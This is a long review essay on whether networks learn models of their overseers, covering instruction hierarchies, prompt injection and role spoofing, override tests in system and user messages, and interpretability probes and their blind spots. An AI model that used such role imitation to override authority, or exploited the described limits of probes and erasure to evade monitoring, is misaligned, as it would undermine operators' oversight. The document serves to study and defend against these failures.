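Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Newton's law of gravitation explains these orbits by a force on each planet proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them.

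To test whether the transformer had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output forces. They first gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the others poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program did find the correct law in all five samples when it was applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the failure didn't come from the data or the search program.

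Vafa and colleagues generalised this test into the inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from limited data in some ways and not others. The probe compares this tendency with a world model, which assigns a state to every input. In a board game, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting position on the board. The researchers give each state an output of 0 or 1 at random, train the network on 100 examples, and record its predictions for new inputs. They repeat this with 100 random assignments and calculate two scores:

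R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB measures whether the network respects the states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. Suppose the states at the valve are "the operator wants more flow", "the operator wants less flow" and "nobody is correcting the valve". A network that treats a slow lean and a quick tap alike whenever both mean "more flow" respects the states. If it also treats pushes for more and less flow alike, it fails to distinguish those two states. A network that gives every push the same output gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

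The researchers calculated these scores for networks that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and for networks trained on a simpler task, in which a marker moves along a line of five positions. The table also includes networks that were probed without any such training.

| Network | Task | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained | Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
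| Transformer, trained | Line | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), trained | Line | 0.782 | 0.921 |

The trained Othello transformer's first choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time. Yet training left its R-IB almost unchanged and made the model more likely to treat different boards alike. Orbits have continuous states, so Vafa and colleagues instead compared the orbit transformer with an ideal learner that knows the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

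Many of the Othello errors involve different boards that allow exactly the same legal moves. A network that only has to predict moves can often treat such boards as the same. The trained transformer distinguished boards with different legal moves fairly well, with a D-IB of 0.625, but scored only 0.458 on boards with the same legal moves. All five types of network tested showed this gap, in both Othello and the line task.

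The trained transformer had still learned something about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict which colour had more pieces, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch. A network can therefore contain useful information about a state without relying on that state when it generalises from a few examples.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit transformer failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. That setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stabilise the predictions. They then varied how many past positions the network was given.

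A network that saw only two positions developed an almost exact representation of the force, which linear probes recovered with an R² of about 0.999. Basic mechanics helps to explain why. If x₀ and x₁ are the last two positions and a is the acceleration, the next position after a short time Δt is approximately

x₂ ≈ 2x₁ − x₀ + a(Δt)².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The network must supply the last term to predict the curve, and for a given planet the acceleration is proportional to the force.

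A network that saw 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton. Probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from this network with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. Its long-range predictions were also more accurate, so representing the force offered no advantage on this task. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the inductive bias probe, so their results don't show that even the two-position network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

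### Which variable a correction classifier would learn

Partner speed, player skill and the shape of an orbit each affected which output was best across much of the training data, and the networks had to infer them from a sequence of events. Under those conditions, the networks learned to represent these variables without labels. Distinguishing boards with the same legal moves would have done little to improve the Othello networks' predictions, and those networks tended to represent such boards as the same.

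A correction classifier has only two labels, so it could merge far more cases. An operator who pushes for more flow and one who pushes for less both produce corrections, while a contractor's deliberate lean and a pressure surge both count as disturbances. If the classifier generalises as the Othello networks did, it will tend to ignore what the operator wants and keep only what separates the two labels, which may be just duration and the last login.

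The classifier would be more likely to learn something about the operator beyond the label if the labels depended on what the operator did after each push, because its task would then be more like the chess network's. Adding a camera would also make this more likely, because it would give the classifier more of the kind of information from which Epstein and Vondrick's decoder recovered goals.

The variable that a classifier uses to predict the overseer might not be the one an engineer would look for. Given the records of a whole shift, a classifier could learn that the operator usually adjusts the valve every 40 minutes and predict a correction when one is due. It could then predict the overseer without representing any reason for the corrections. Limiting the classifier to the current push would prevent it from learning this rhythm, but would also remove the memory it needs to detect a new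 crew.

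## Language models trained to tell authorised instructions from other text

The most widely used systems that learn to recognise corrections are language models rather than robots. A language model that works as an assistant takes instructions from an application's developer and its user. It also reads web pages, emails and files, which may themselves contain instructions. If a user asks for a summary of an email that includes the sentence "delete the database", the model should mention the sentence but not act on it. In terms of the valve example, an instruction from the developer or user is a correction, and one that only appears in a document is a disturbance.

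These models have to distinguish instructions by whether their author has authority, which the robots' classifiers did not have to do. Whoever wrote the email may sincerely want the database deleted, but has no authority over the model. There is usually no separate classifier for this, so the network that writes the answers has to learn the distinction. This makes language models the largest real-world case of learned correction recognition.

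### Role tags and the ranking of sources

A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software starts each message in the sequence with a role tag, made up of a special marker and a token that names the source. The system message usually holds the developer's instructions, user messages come from the person typing, and tool messages contain what the model has retrieved. Only the software can insert the special markers, so they serve much the same purpose as the signature from the operator's badge.

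A network can identify the source of a sentence by looking back to the last special marker and reading the role beside it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can do this without error. But the network has to learn to do it, because trusted and untrusted words pass through the same embedding, the step that turns each token into a list of numbers, and those numbers don't record the source (*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, 2026).

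The source of a message also doesn't fully determine whether a model should treat it as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) stresses that no message is inherently an instruction or data. The same email is data if the user wants a summary, but it can contain instructions to follow if the user asks the model to deal with its requests.

When instructions conflict, the model should follow the more privileged one. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege as its level of authority, which depends on how much the system's designer trusts the instruction's source. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI trains models to rank four sources: system, developer, user and tool. In this scheme, the system message comes from the model's maker, and the developer has a separate role.

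The model applies the ranking by elimination, starting with every possible response and keeping those that satisfy the system message. It then applies the developer's instructions, the user's and finally the tool's, ignoring any instruction that would eliminate all the remaining responses. If a language model ran the valve and its system message capped the opening at 60%, it would obey a user who asked for 50% and ignore one who asked for 80%.

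Guo and colleagues' training tasks each pair a simple high-ranking rule, such as a word the answer must contain, with a lower-ranking message that another model writes to get the rule broken. A short program checks whether the response follows the rule, and reinforcement learning rewards the model when it does. A model could get much of this reward by refusing anything that mentions a password, so the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusals as failures. Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score on the harmless requests from 79% to 100%. These scores measure only responses, so they don't show how the model tells sources apart.

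### The same refusal for either source

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested whether such training makes a model respond to the source of an instruction. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data designed to teach the ranking. They then wrote system messages that set a job and a limit, such as giving general financial tips but refusing to recommend investments. In each test, the user asked for something beyond the limit. In one version, the user's message also told the model to ignore the limit. In the other, that instruction came at the end of the system message, so it had the same source as the limit. The table shows how often each model refused.

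| | Override from the user | Override in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The tuned model hardly distinguished the two sources, although the untuned model did. The tuned model had probably learned to refuse whenever a sentence of that kind appeared, whoever wrote it. A valve controller with the same fault would resist a certain kind of push from the shift operator as firmly as the same push from a contractor.

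The test covered only 50 scenarios. Also, a system message that sets a limit and then withdraws it contradicts itself, so a good model needn't follow the withdrawal every time. But a model that tracked authority should at least have responded differently to an override in the system message than to one in the user's message. Standard tests would have missed the problem because they put the override only in the user's message, where the tuned model scores almost perfectly.

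### Task type and closeness to the start

To find out what models use instead of the tags, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 2,300 examples with no hostile text. In each example, the system message set a task, and the user's message could be read either as input for that task or as a separate request. One task was to predict whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. When the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the right response was "Hypothetical", not a discussion of immortality.

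Fine-tuning greatly improved the model's scores on four sets of test messages from users who tried to override the system message. But the model still failed on some easy cases. When a user asked for a grammar check, for example, it did the check instead of the task in the system message. Similar tasks had appeared in the system messages during training, so the model may have treated that type of task as authorised wherever it occurred.

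The researchers checked this by swapping only the contents of the system and user messages. A model that relied on the tags should then have carried out the other text. The trained model's outputs stayed largely the same, which suggests that it recognised instructions by the type of task. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the share of correct responses from 33% to 96% on one of the two hardest test sets and from 33% to 72% on the other.

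The repaired model had another shortcut. In training, every system message had begun with the task, but developers often put something more general first, such as "You are an AI assistant". When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences like this before the task, accuracy in one test fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences lowered accuracy much less when they came after the task.

Because extra sentences change the meaning of a message as well as the position of the task, the researchers also tried inserting blank tokens, and then changing only the position numbers, which record the order of the tokens. In both cases, the further the task was from the start of the text, the less the model treated it as an instruction. The model had apparently learned to treat whatever comes first as having authority.

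More varied training data weakened this shortcut too, but Wang and colleagues expect any dataset to contain others. They suggest that models rely on shortcuts because the tags are a weak signal, so they tried to strengthen the difference between roles by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system message and the user's message. If the last system token is number 8, the first user token becomes number 9 + d, where d is 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same.

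With the original 2,300 examples, this fix raised Llama's scores on the two hardest test sets from 33% on both to 62% and 37%. Its score on one easier set fell from 90% to 85%. On the hardest sets, a second model, Gemma, improved from 70% to 92% and from 37% to 50%. The fix lowered Llama's accuracy on ordinary messages by at most two percentage points.

*ASIDE* (2025) takes a similar approach, rotating the embedding of every token that the developer has marked as data. A 90-degree rotation separated instructions from data best, scoring 71.4% on the model Qwen3-8B. Both methods make it easier for the network to use a cue about the text's source, but neither adds information about the person who wrote it.

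### Reading the role from activations

Wang and colleagues inferred the shortcuts from what the models wrote. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the network's activations with role probes, linear probes that estimate which role the network assigns to each token. They trained the probes on passages of ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in turn in the tags for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. Because the words were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the changes the tags made to the activations. Real conversations are poor training data for such a probe because text in user tags also sounds like a user.

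Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model in the conversation was gpt-oss-20b, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning text an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With no tags, the figure was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, it was 85% again, and the probability for the user role was only 2%.

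They repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models. The table shows text written by real users, first under its correct tags and then under tool tags.

| Model | Reading as "user" under user tags | Reading as "user" under tool tags | Reading as "tool" under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
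| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags had some effect, but style had a much larger one. For the system role, position mattered most, as one would expect from Wang and colleagues' experiments. In gpt-oss-20b, the probability of being read as system text was close to 100% for untagged text at the very start of a sequence, but only about 5% for a correctly tagged system message that began at the hundredth token.

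The ratio of the two readings also helped predict whether a model would follow the user's instruction when it conflicted with the system message. On 160 such prompts, the ratio had an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens. People can exploit this weakness by imitating a trusted source, and Edelman and colleagues found that every model they tested in 2026 was vulnerable.

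The probe was trained without conversational text, so its response to untagged reasoning suggests that tags and style change the activations in overlapping ways. The network might still represent the tag separately in a way this probe doesn't detect. Edelman and colleagues got better results by training role probes on whole conversations made of random tokens. By comparing each reading with the true role, which is always available to the software, they could detect almost perfectly when a model had misidentified the source of a message.

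### Models that do better

Later work by Edelman and colleagues in 2026 suggests that style isn't the main cue for every model. They showed models a conversation and asked whether a snippet came from a tool. In some conversations the content pointed to the wrong role, and in others the content was random and only the formatting was misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong when the content was misleading but failed when the formatting was, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

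When Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading formatting, it got no better at resisting misleading content. Training against misleading content raised its accuracy on a few kinds of misleading formatting, but to no more than 36%. In ordinary conversations, a rule that accepts only genuine markers gives the same answers as one that also accepts imitations, so training on those conversations can't teach a model to prefer the right rule. The valve's labels had the same limitation when they included no stolen badges.

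Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated three properties of an instruction that usually go together: its position, its role tag, and any words that name its source. They tested 14 open models and collected nearly 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. In tasks that involved using a tool or writing a file, they also sent a policy in two ways: under the genuine system or developer tag that gives it authority, and in a user message with a line of text naming the operator as its source. Every model followed the policy less often under the genuine tag, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

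Some models do follow an instruction more often when it has the system tag. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight models followed a system instruction over a conflicting one from the user, and subtracted how often they followed the same instruction when both came from the user. The difference was 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and close to zero for the smallest Gemma 4 model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was −29 points, so moving an instruction into the system message made the model less likely to follow it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) also finds that changing the role tag around the same statement affects whether models point out an error in it.

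### Person variable or source cue

These models represent who is speaking, but authority and style normally go together, so ordinary conversations can't show which one the representation tracks. When Ye and colleagues separated the two, the probe's readings mostly followed style. By that test, the role feature is a source cue, like the login bit at the valve, which recorded the last code typed rather than who was at the lever. The role feature is a far richer cue than the length of a push, because the network has to combine vocabulary, grammar and context to compute it.

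A model that identified every tag correctly would also have information only about which channel the text came through, because an intruder at the user's keyboard gets the same tag as the user.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found something closer to a person variable, in this case the user's intent. In their prompts, the user asks the model either to execute a command, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", or to summarise a note that contains it. The command is sometimes in quotation marks. Yu and colleagues trained probes on prompts in which quotation marks tended to go with one kind of request, and tested them on prompts with the opposite pattern. The probes still told the two kinds of request apart with an AUC of 0.92 in both models tested. A classifier given only surface features, such as length, punctuation and position, scored 0.51.

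Here the command is an instruction only if the user wants it executed, so the feature carries information about the user's purpose. But the user states that purpose outright, so the network only has to recognise a request to execute or to summarise, which is much easier than inferring a purpose from a push.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether changing this feature would change what the model did. They took pairs of requests that needed different tools and copied one request's activations into the other, but only along the direction that separates instructions from data. This never changed the choice of tool in the layers they tested up to layer 16, but it changed 82% to 98% of choices in layers 18 to 22. Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so the swap must have transferred something besides their status, and the direction evidently also carries information about which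 tool to use in those later layers.

A probe can also detect the model's decision rather than its view of who has authority. In Llama-3.1-8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a probe to predict with 97% accuracy which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow, compared with 80% when they predicted from the type of conflict and the style of the messages. But the model followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model represents which instruction should take priority.

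### What the models had already read

Before training on role tags, all the full-scale models in these studies went through pretraining, which rewards a network for predicting the next word in huge amounts of human writing. The next word in a play, an interview or a forum thread depends on who is speaking, so a feature for the speaker is useful, as a feature for player skill was in the chess network. Training on tags may only have attached the tags to features that already existed, which would help explain why Ye and colleagues' probe still works without tags.

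Other evidence suggests that pretraining plays a part. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of conflicting formatting rules and put the rule that should take priority in the system message. The models followed that rule in only 10% to 46% of responses on average, although they followed rules given alone 75% to 91% of the time. In the 2026 version of the paper, Geng and colleagues report that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than the system and user roles did. They suggest that the models learned these social patterns in pretraining.

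*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) reports probes trained to predict which side Llama-3.1-8B would take in conflicts between system and user, and in social conflicts, such as a chief executive against an intern. The direction for system-user conflicts was distinct from the directions for social ones. Social authority may therefore come from human writing and system authority from the tags, but this comparison doesn't show when either appeared.

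Some social cues have little influence on language models. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), describing a partner's credentials had an effect of 6%, which could be due to chance, while stating whose judgement took precedence had an effect of 35%.

In one experiment, Edelman and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial conversations containing no human text. They drew the tokens at random, with different probabilities for users, tools and assistants. Even after training with special markers, the network identified roles from the content. When the researchers added examples with misleading content, it switched to using formatting but didn't learn to tell genuine markers from imitations.

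A network can therefore learn to infer the speaker from content without training on human-written text. But this experiment included its own pretraining stage, in which 90% of the conversations had no markers and the speaker could be inferred only from content. Applying role probes to the same language model before and after its training on tags would show more directly what the tags added.

A valve classifier that starts from random weights and learns from 1,000 labelled pushes has no such history. The language models are good evidence that it would rely on shortcuts, but little evidence that the labels would give it a feature for the person pushing. If the engineer instead fine-tuned a pretrained language model to sort the pushes, perhaps with the plant's written logs as an extra input, that classifier would probably contain features for people from the start, whatever the labels required.

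## Whether interpretability tools could find the hidden model or rule it out

Much of the evidence from language models and game-playing agents came from linear probes, such as those for a speaker's role or a partner's speed. A probe computes a weighted sum of a network's activations plus an offset, w·a + b, and outputs yes when the result is above zero. The researcher fits w and b to inputs with known answers, then tests the probe on other inputs. If it does better than chance there, the activations contain information about what the probe was trained to detect. But the probe is a classifier trained separately from the network, and the network itself may never compute anything like w·a + b.

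### What the probe learned by itself

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

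At the valve, an engineer could toss a coin for each recorded push, train a probe to predict the tosses from some replays of those pushes, and test it on other replays. If the probe predicts authority with 96% accuracy and the tosses with 55%, its selectivity is 41 points. If it predicts the tosses with 94% accuracy, it can memorise individual pushes, so its 96% accuracy on authority is only weak evidence that the classifier represents authority. Probes with hidden layers can memorise more, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

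A network with random weights, like the one Karvonen used to check the chess probes, is another useful comparison because its later layers also retain information about its inputs.

Control tasks still detect a probe that memorises, but a probe can pass them by detecting a property that only correlates with the intended one. If operators at the valve push longer than contractors do, a probe for authority can detect duration instead, and it will pass the coin test. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite two recent studies of this problem in probes for hostile instructions. One found that probes relied on which dataset a text came from. The other found that length, position or visual appearance could explain a nearly perfect score. The remedy is to build test cases that differ only in the property the probe is meant to detect.

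### Erasing a feature and swapping it

Researchers test whether a network uses some information by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes. In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used a method called amnesic probing to remove properties such as parts of speech from the activations of the language model BERT, then measured how well it still predicted missing words. To remove a property, they trained a probe to read it, deleted the direction the probe used, and repeated the process with a new probe. This could also damage unrelated information, so they deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. How easily a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much removing it hurt BERT's performance.

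LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the repeated deletions with one calculation. A linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every answer. LEACE therefore makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

Suppose two units average (3, 1) when the person at the valve is entitled to push and (1, 1) when they aren't. If the two cases are equally common and the units otherwise vary independently, LEACE sets the first unit to 2 for every push and leaves the second unchanged. Its guarantee covers only linear probes at the point in the network where it is applied. Later layers aren't linear, so they may still recover whether the person was entitled to push.

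Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output changes to match the first. The copy has to be narrow, because copying all the activations would transfer the output regardless of what they represented. Yu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when swapping an "instruction" direction also changed which tool a language model chose.

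Steering is a related method that raises or lowers a feature by a chosen amount. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku reacts to a user's stated intent. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user meant harm. Goel and colleagues traced the fall to features that detect harm and a feature for refusal, which together drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. When they lowered only the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%. So the refusal feature helps to control the model's reaction to bad intent, but the harm features are better candidates for representing the intent itself.

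### Searching without a named target

Probing and erasure require the engineer to specify a quantity first. To find a model of the operator that nobody thought to look for, the engineer needs a list of what the network represents.

The obvious parts to search are the network's individual units, usually called neurons. Anthropic (2023) explained that researchers had turned away from them because many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons.

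A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network that turns the activations a into a much longer list of features f, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations as â = Df + b. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. The researcher then looks at which inputs activate each feature. For the valve, an autoencoder might turn 128 activations into 1,000 features, one of which is active only near the end of an operator's shift.

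By 2025 the method had disappointed many of its users. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature for "God" might also respond to text with no religious content. For practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods generally did at least as well.

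Researchers have since returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than probes trained on labelled examples, but helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. An engineer checking for a concept they can name in advance, such as authority, should therefore start with a probe, and use neurons to look for concepts they can't name.

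### A test for the valve classifier

Suppose the valve classifier is a recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers. It receives the force readings, the chip's signature, the last login, the tank level, the duty roster and a list of operators whose permission a supervisor has suspended. In its training labels, a push by someone who isn't entitled to move the valve counts as a disturbance.

The engineer records 500 pushes by logged-in operators and replays each push twice. In one replay the operator's shift is still running, and in the other it ended ten minutes earlier, so the operator is no longer entitled to push. The force, signature and login are the same in both replays, and only the time on the roster differs.

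A probe trained on these replays might therefore read only the roster. To check, the engineer tests it on new pushes where the shift is still running but a supervisor has suspended the operator. If the probe is right 90% of the time, the network has probably combined both facts into one value for entitlement. If it almost always outputs "entitled", it has found a feature for the roster, which still shows the operator on shift. The usual comparisons are a probe trained on the coin-toss labels and one trained on an untrained copy of the network. A person variable that passes this test may still be little more than a lookup of permissions.

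Next, the engineer erases the probe's direction from the network's memory and measures the classifier's accuracy again. Half of the replays are corrections and half are disturbances, with identical pushes, so a classifier with no information about authority should be right 50% of the time. If accuracy falls from 95% to 52%, the classifier was using that direction. Accuracy should stay near 95% if the engineer erases a random direction instead, or tests the classifier on pressure surges, which it can recognise from the force alone. The engineer can confirm the result by patching, which means copying the value along the probe's direction from an entitled replay into its unentitled twin. The classifier should then switch from resisting to yielding.

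To test for a predictive overseer model, the engineer then records what operators did in the minute after each push, such as letting go, pushing harder or pressing the emergency stop. The engineer trains a simple predictor to forecast these actions from the network's memory while the tank is low, then tests it when the tank is nearly full. For comparison, a second predictor uses the raw inputs and a third uses the memory of the untrained network.

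The memory can't contain more about the current situation than the inputs do. But if it lets a predictor learn from fewer examples and cope with new circumstances, training has probably already produced part of a model of the operator. The inductive bias probe relies on similar reasoning. The engineer should repeat the test with other changes, such as a shift handover, because a single value for entitlement might improve a few forecasts by itself.

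| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The probe reads the roster but fails on suspensions, and erasure affects only the roster trials | A source cue |
| The probe works on both, and erasure lowers accuracy on both, but the memory doesn't help to forecast the operator's actions | A person variable |
| The memory also improves forecasts in new circumstances, and erasing the features behind them changes the classifier's decisions | A predictive overseer model |
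| The probe works on both, but erasure changes nothing | Information about authority that the classifier may not use |
| The probe does no better than on the untrained network | No evidence that training created a feature for authority |

Intent is harder to test this way because most of the evidence about it is in the push itself. Once the engineer holds the push fixed, they can vary intent only by changing circumstances such as the tank level.

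### Five signals and two kinds of attack

Gupta and Tembey made this kind of comparison in October 2026 with two open language models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each prompt combined a task from the user with external content, such as a support ticket. In 2,000 prompts per model, the external content included a hostile instruction. Another 1,000 prompts were benign and used the same template, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the layout.

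They adapted five methods to give each prompt a score:

- The presence probe (PIShield) reads the activations at the end of the prompt, and learns from examples with and without hostile instructions.
- The concept readout (J-lens) translates activations into words, and a classifier looks among them for words such as "injection" and "fraud".
- The attention measure (Attention Tracker) compares how much the model draws on the external content and on the user's task.
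- The role probe, adapted from Ye and colleagues, measures how closely the external content resembles a system message in the activations.
- The exposure probe learned from recordings of other agents to detect whether a model had just read an attack.

Gupta and Tembey report each result as an AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of the earlier probes. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign prompt. They calculated it separately for attacks the model obeyed and attacks it didn't, always against the same 1,000 benign prompts.

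| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence probe | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Concept readout | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention measure | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

The 0.949 means that a successful attack on Qwen outscored a benign prompt about 95% of the time. It doesn't measure how well attention distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones, and no column compares those two directly. BASIS, a concurrent study that Gupta and Tembey cite, made that comparison. Its attack detector separated attacks from clean prompts perfectly but scored only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe trained to predict success scored 0.953.

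Gupta and Tembey's explanation is that a blatant attack is easy to recognise and therefore easy to refuse, while a subtler one may go unrecognised and still shape the response. The presence probe and the concept readout would then respond mostly to recognition, and the other three mostly to influence. But a model that recognises an attack doesn't always resist it. In an experiment they cite on a smaller Qwen model, the exposure probe flagged 634 steps that contained an attack, and in 47% of them the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend itself.

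Differences in wording could account for part of the pattern. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that added a sentence presenting the hostile instruction as authoritative. These versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, or 41%, so a method might be detecting the added sentence. But they make up only 53 of the 800 on Qwen, where the methods show the same split. The benign examples that Gupta and Tembey print are ordinary documents, such as an excerpt from Jordanian labour law, so some of the scores may also reflect the difference between instructions and other text.

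In the valve case, a probe could similarly show that the classifier registers the end of a shift on every push, even though its decision depends on the force. Only erasure or patching would reveal what the decision depends on.

### Why finding nothing proves little

An engineer can show that the classifier tracks its operators by finding one feature that passes the valve test, but ruling this out would require excluding every feature that could track them, including ones nobody has thought of. For example, if the classifier had learned that operators adjust the valve every 40 minutes, a test for authority would not detect this.

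The feature may also take a form that linear tools miss. Suppose exactly one of two units is on when the person is entitled to push, and otherwise both are on or both are off. If the two patterns in each case are equally common, each unit is on half the time whether or not the person is entitled, so a standard linear probe ends up with a constant guess and LEACE has nothing to erase. Yet the next layer can recover the answer with two units that respond to the difference between the first two. A probe with a hidden layer would find it too, but such probes are better at memorising, so the engineer would need to check their selectivity carefully.

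Researchers don't yet know how common such codes are. Anthropic's interpretability researchers write in the Transformer Circuits Thread that most of their field's methods could adapt to multidimensional features, but that they would be "back to the drawing board" if representations weren't mathematically linear. Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that sparse autoencoders already miss information that networks store in how features combine.

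Training a model to remove a feature doesn't prove that the feature is gone. Shone and Dunlap examined language models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Similarly, a valve classifier trained until no probe could detect authority in it might still represent authority in a form those probes can't detect.

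If the network is too large to inspect in full, there is also sampling error. If an engineer inspects 300 units at random and finds none that track the operator, up to about 1% of all units could still do so, at 95% confidence. This is because the probability of missing them all is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where p is their share of the network, and this equals 5% when p is about 1%. In a model with 442,368 neurons, 1% is about 4,400. If the engineer recognises such a unit only 80% of the time, the limit rises to about 1.2%. A single unit might be enough to track the operator, and a random sample would have to cover 95% of the network to have a 95% chance of including it.

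Inputs need sampling too. A unit that activates in one push out of 10,000, perhaps only in an emergency, has about a 90% chance of staying inactive in all 1,000 test pushes. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes a similar point about neurons in language models. Unfamiliar inputs matter most for safety, so the author wants neuron descriptions tested on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model must learn on the spot.

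### Reading every unit of a small network

A correction classifier can be small enough for an engineer to inspect every unit rather than a sample. ADAPT's policy, for example, has 896 hidden units. Larger sweeps are already practical. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of a language model's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model who it was. In about 4% of the replies, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

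Researchers disagree about how much such a reading would reveal. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that neurons only seemed to mix unrelated concepts. On this account, the famous cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but without making it larger. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

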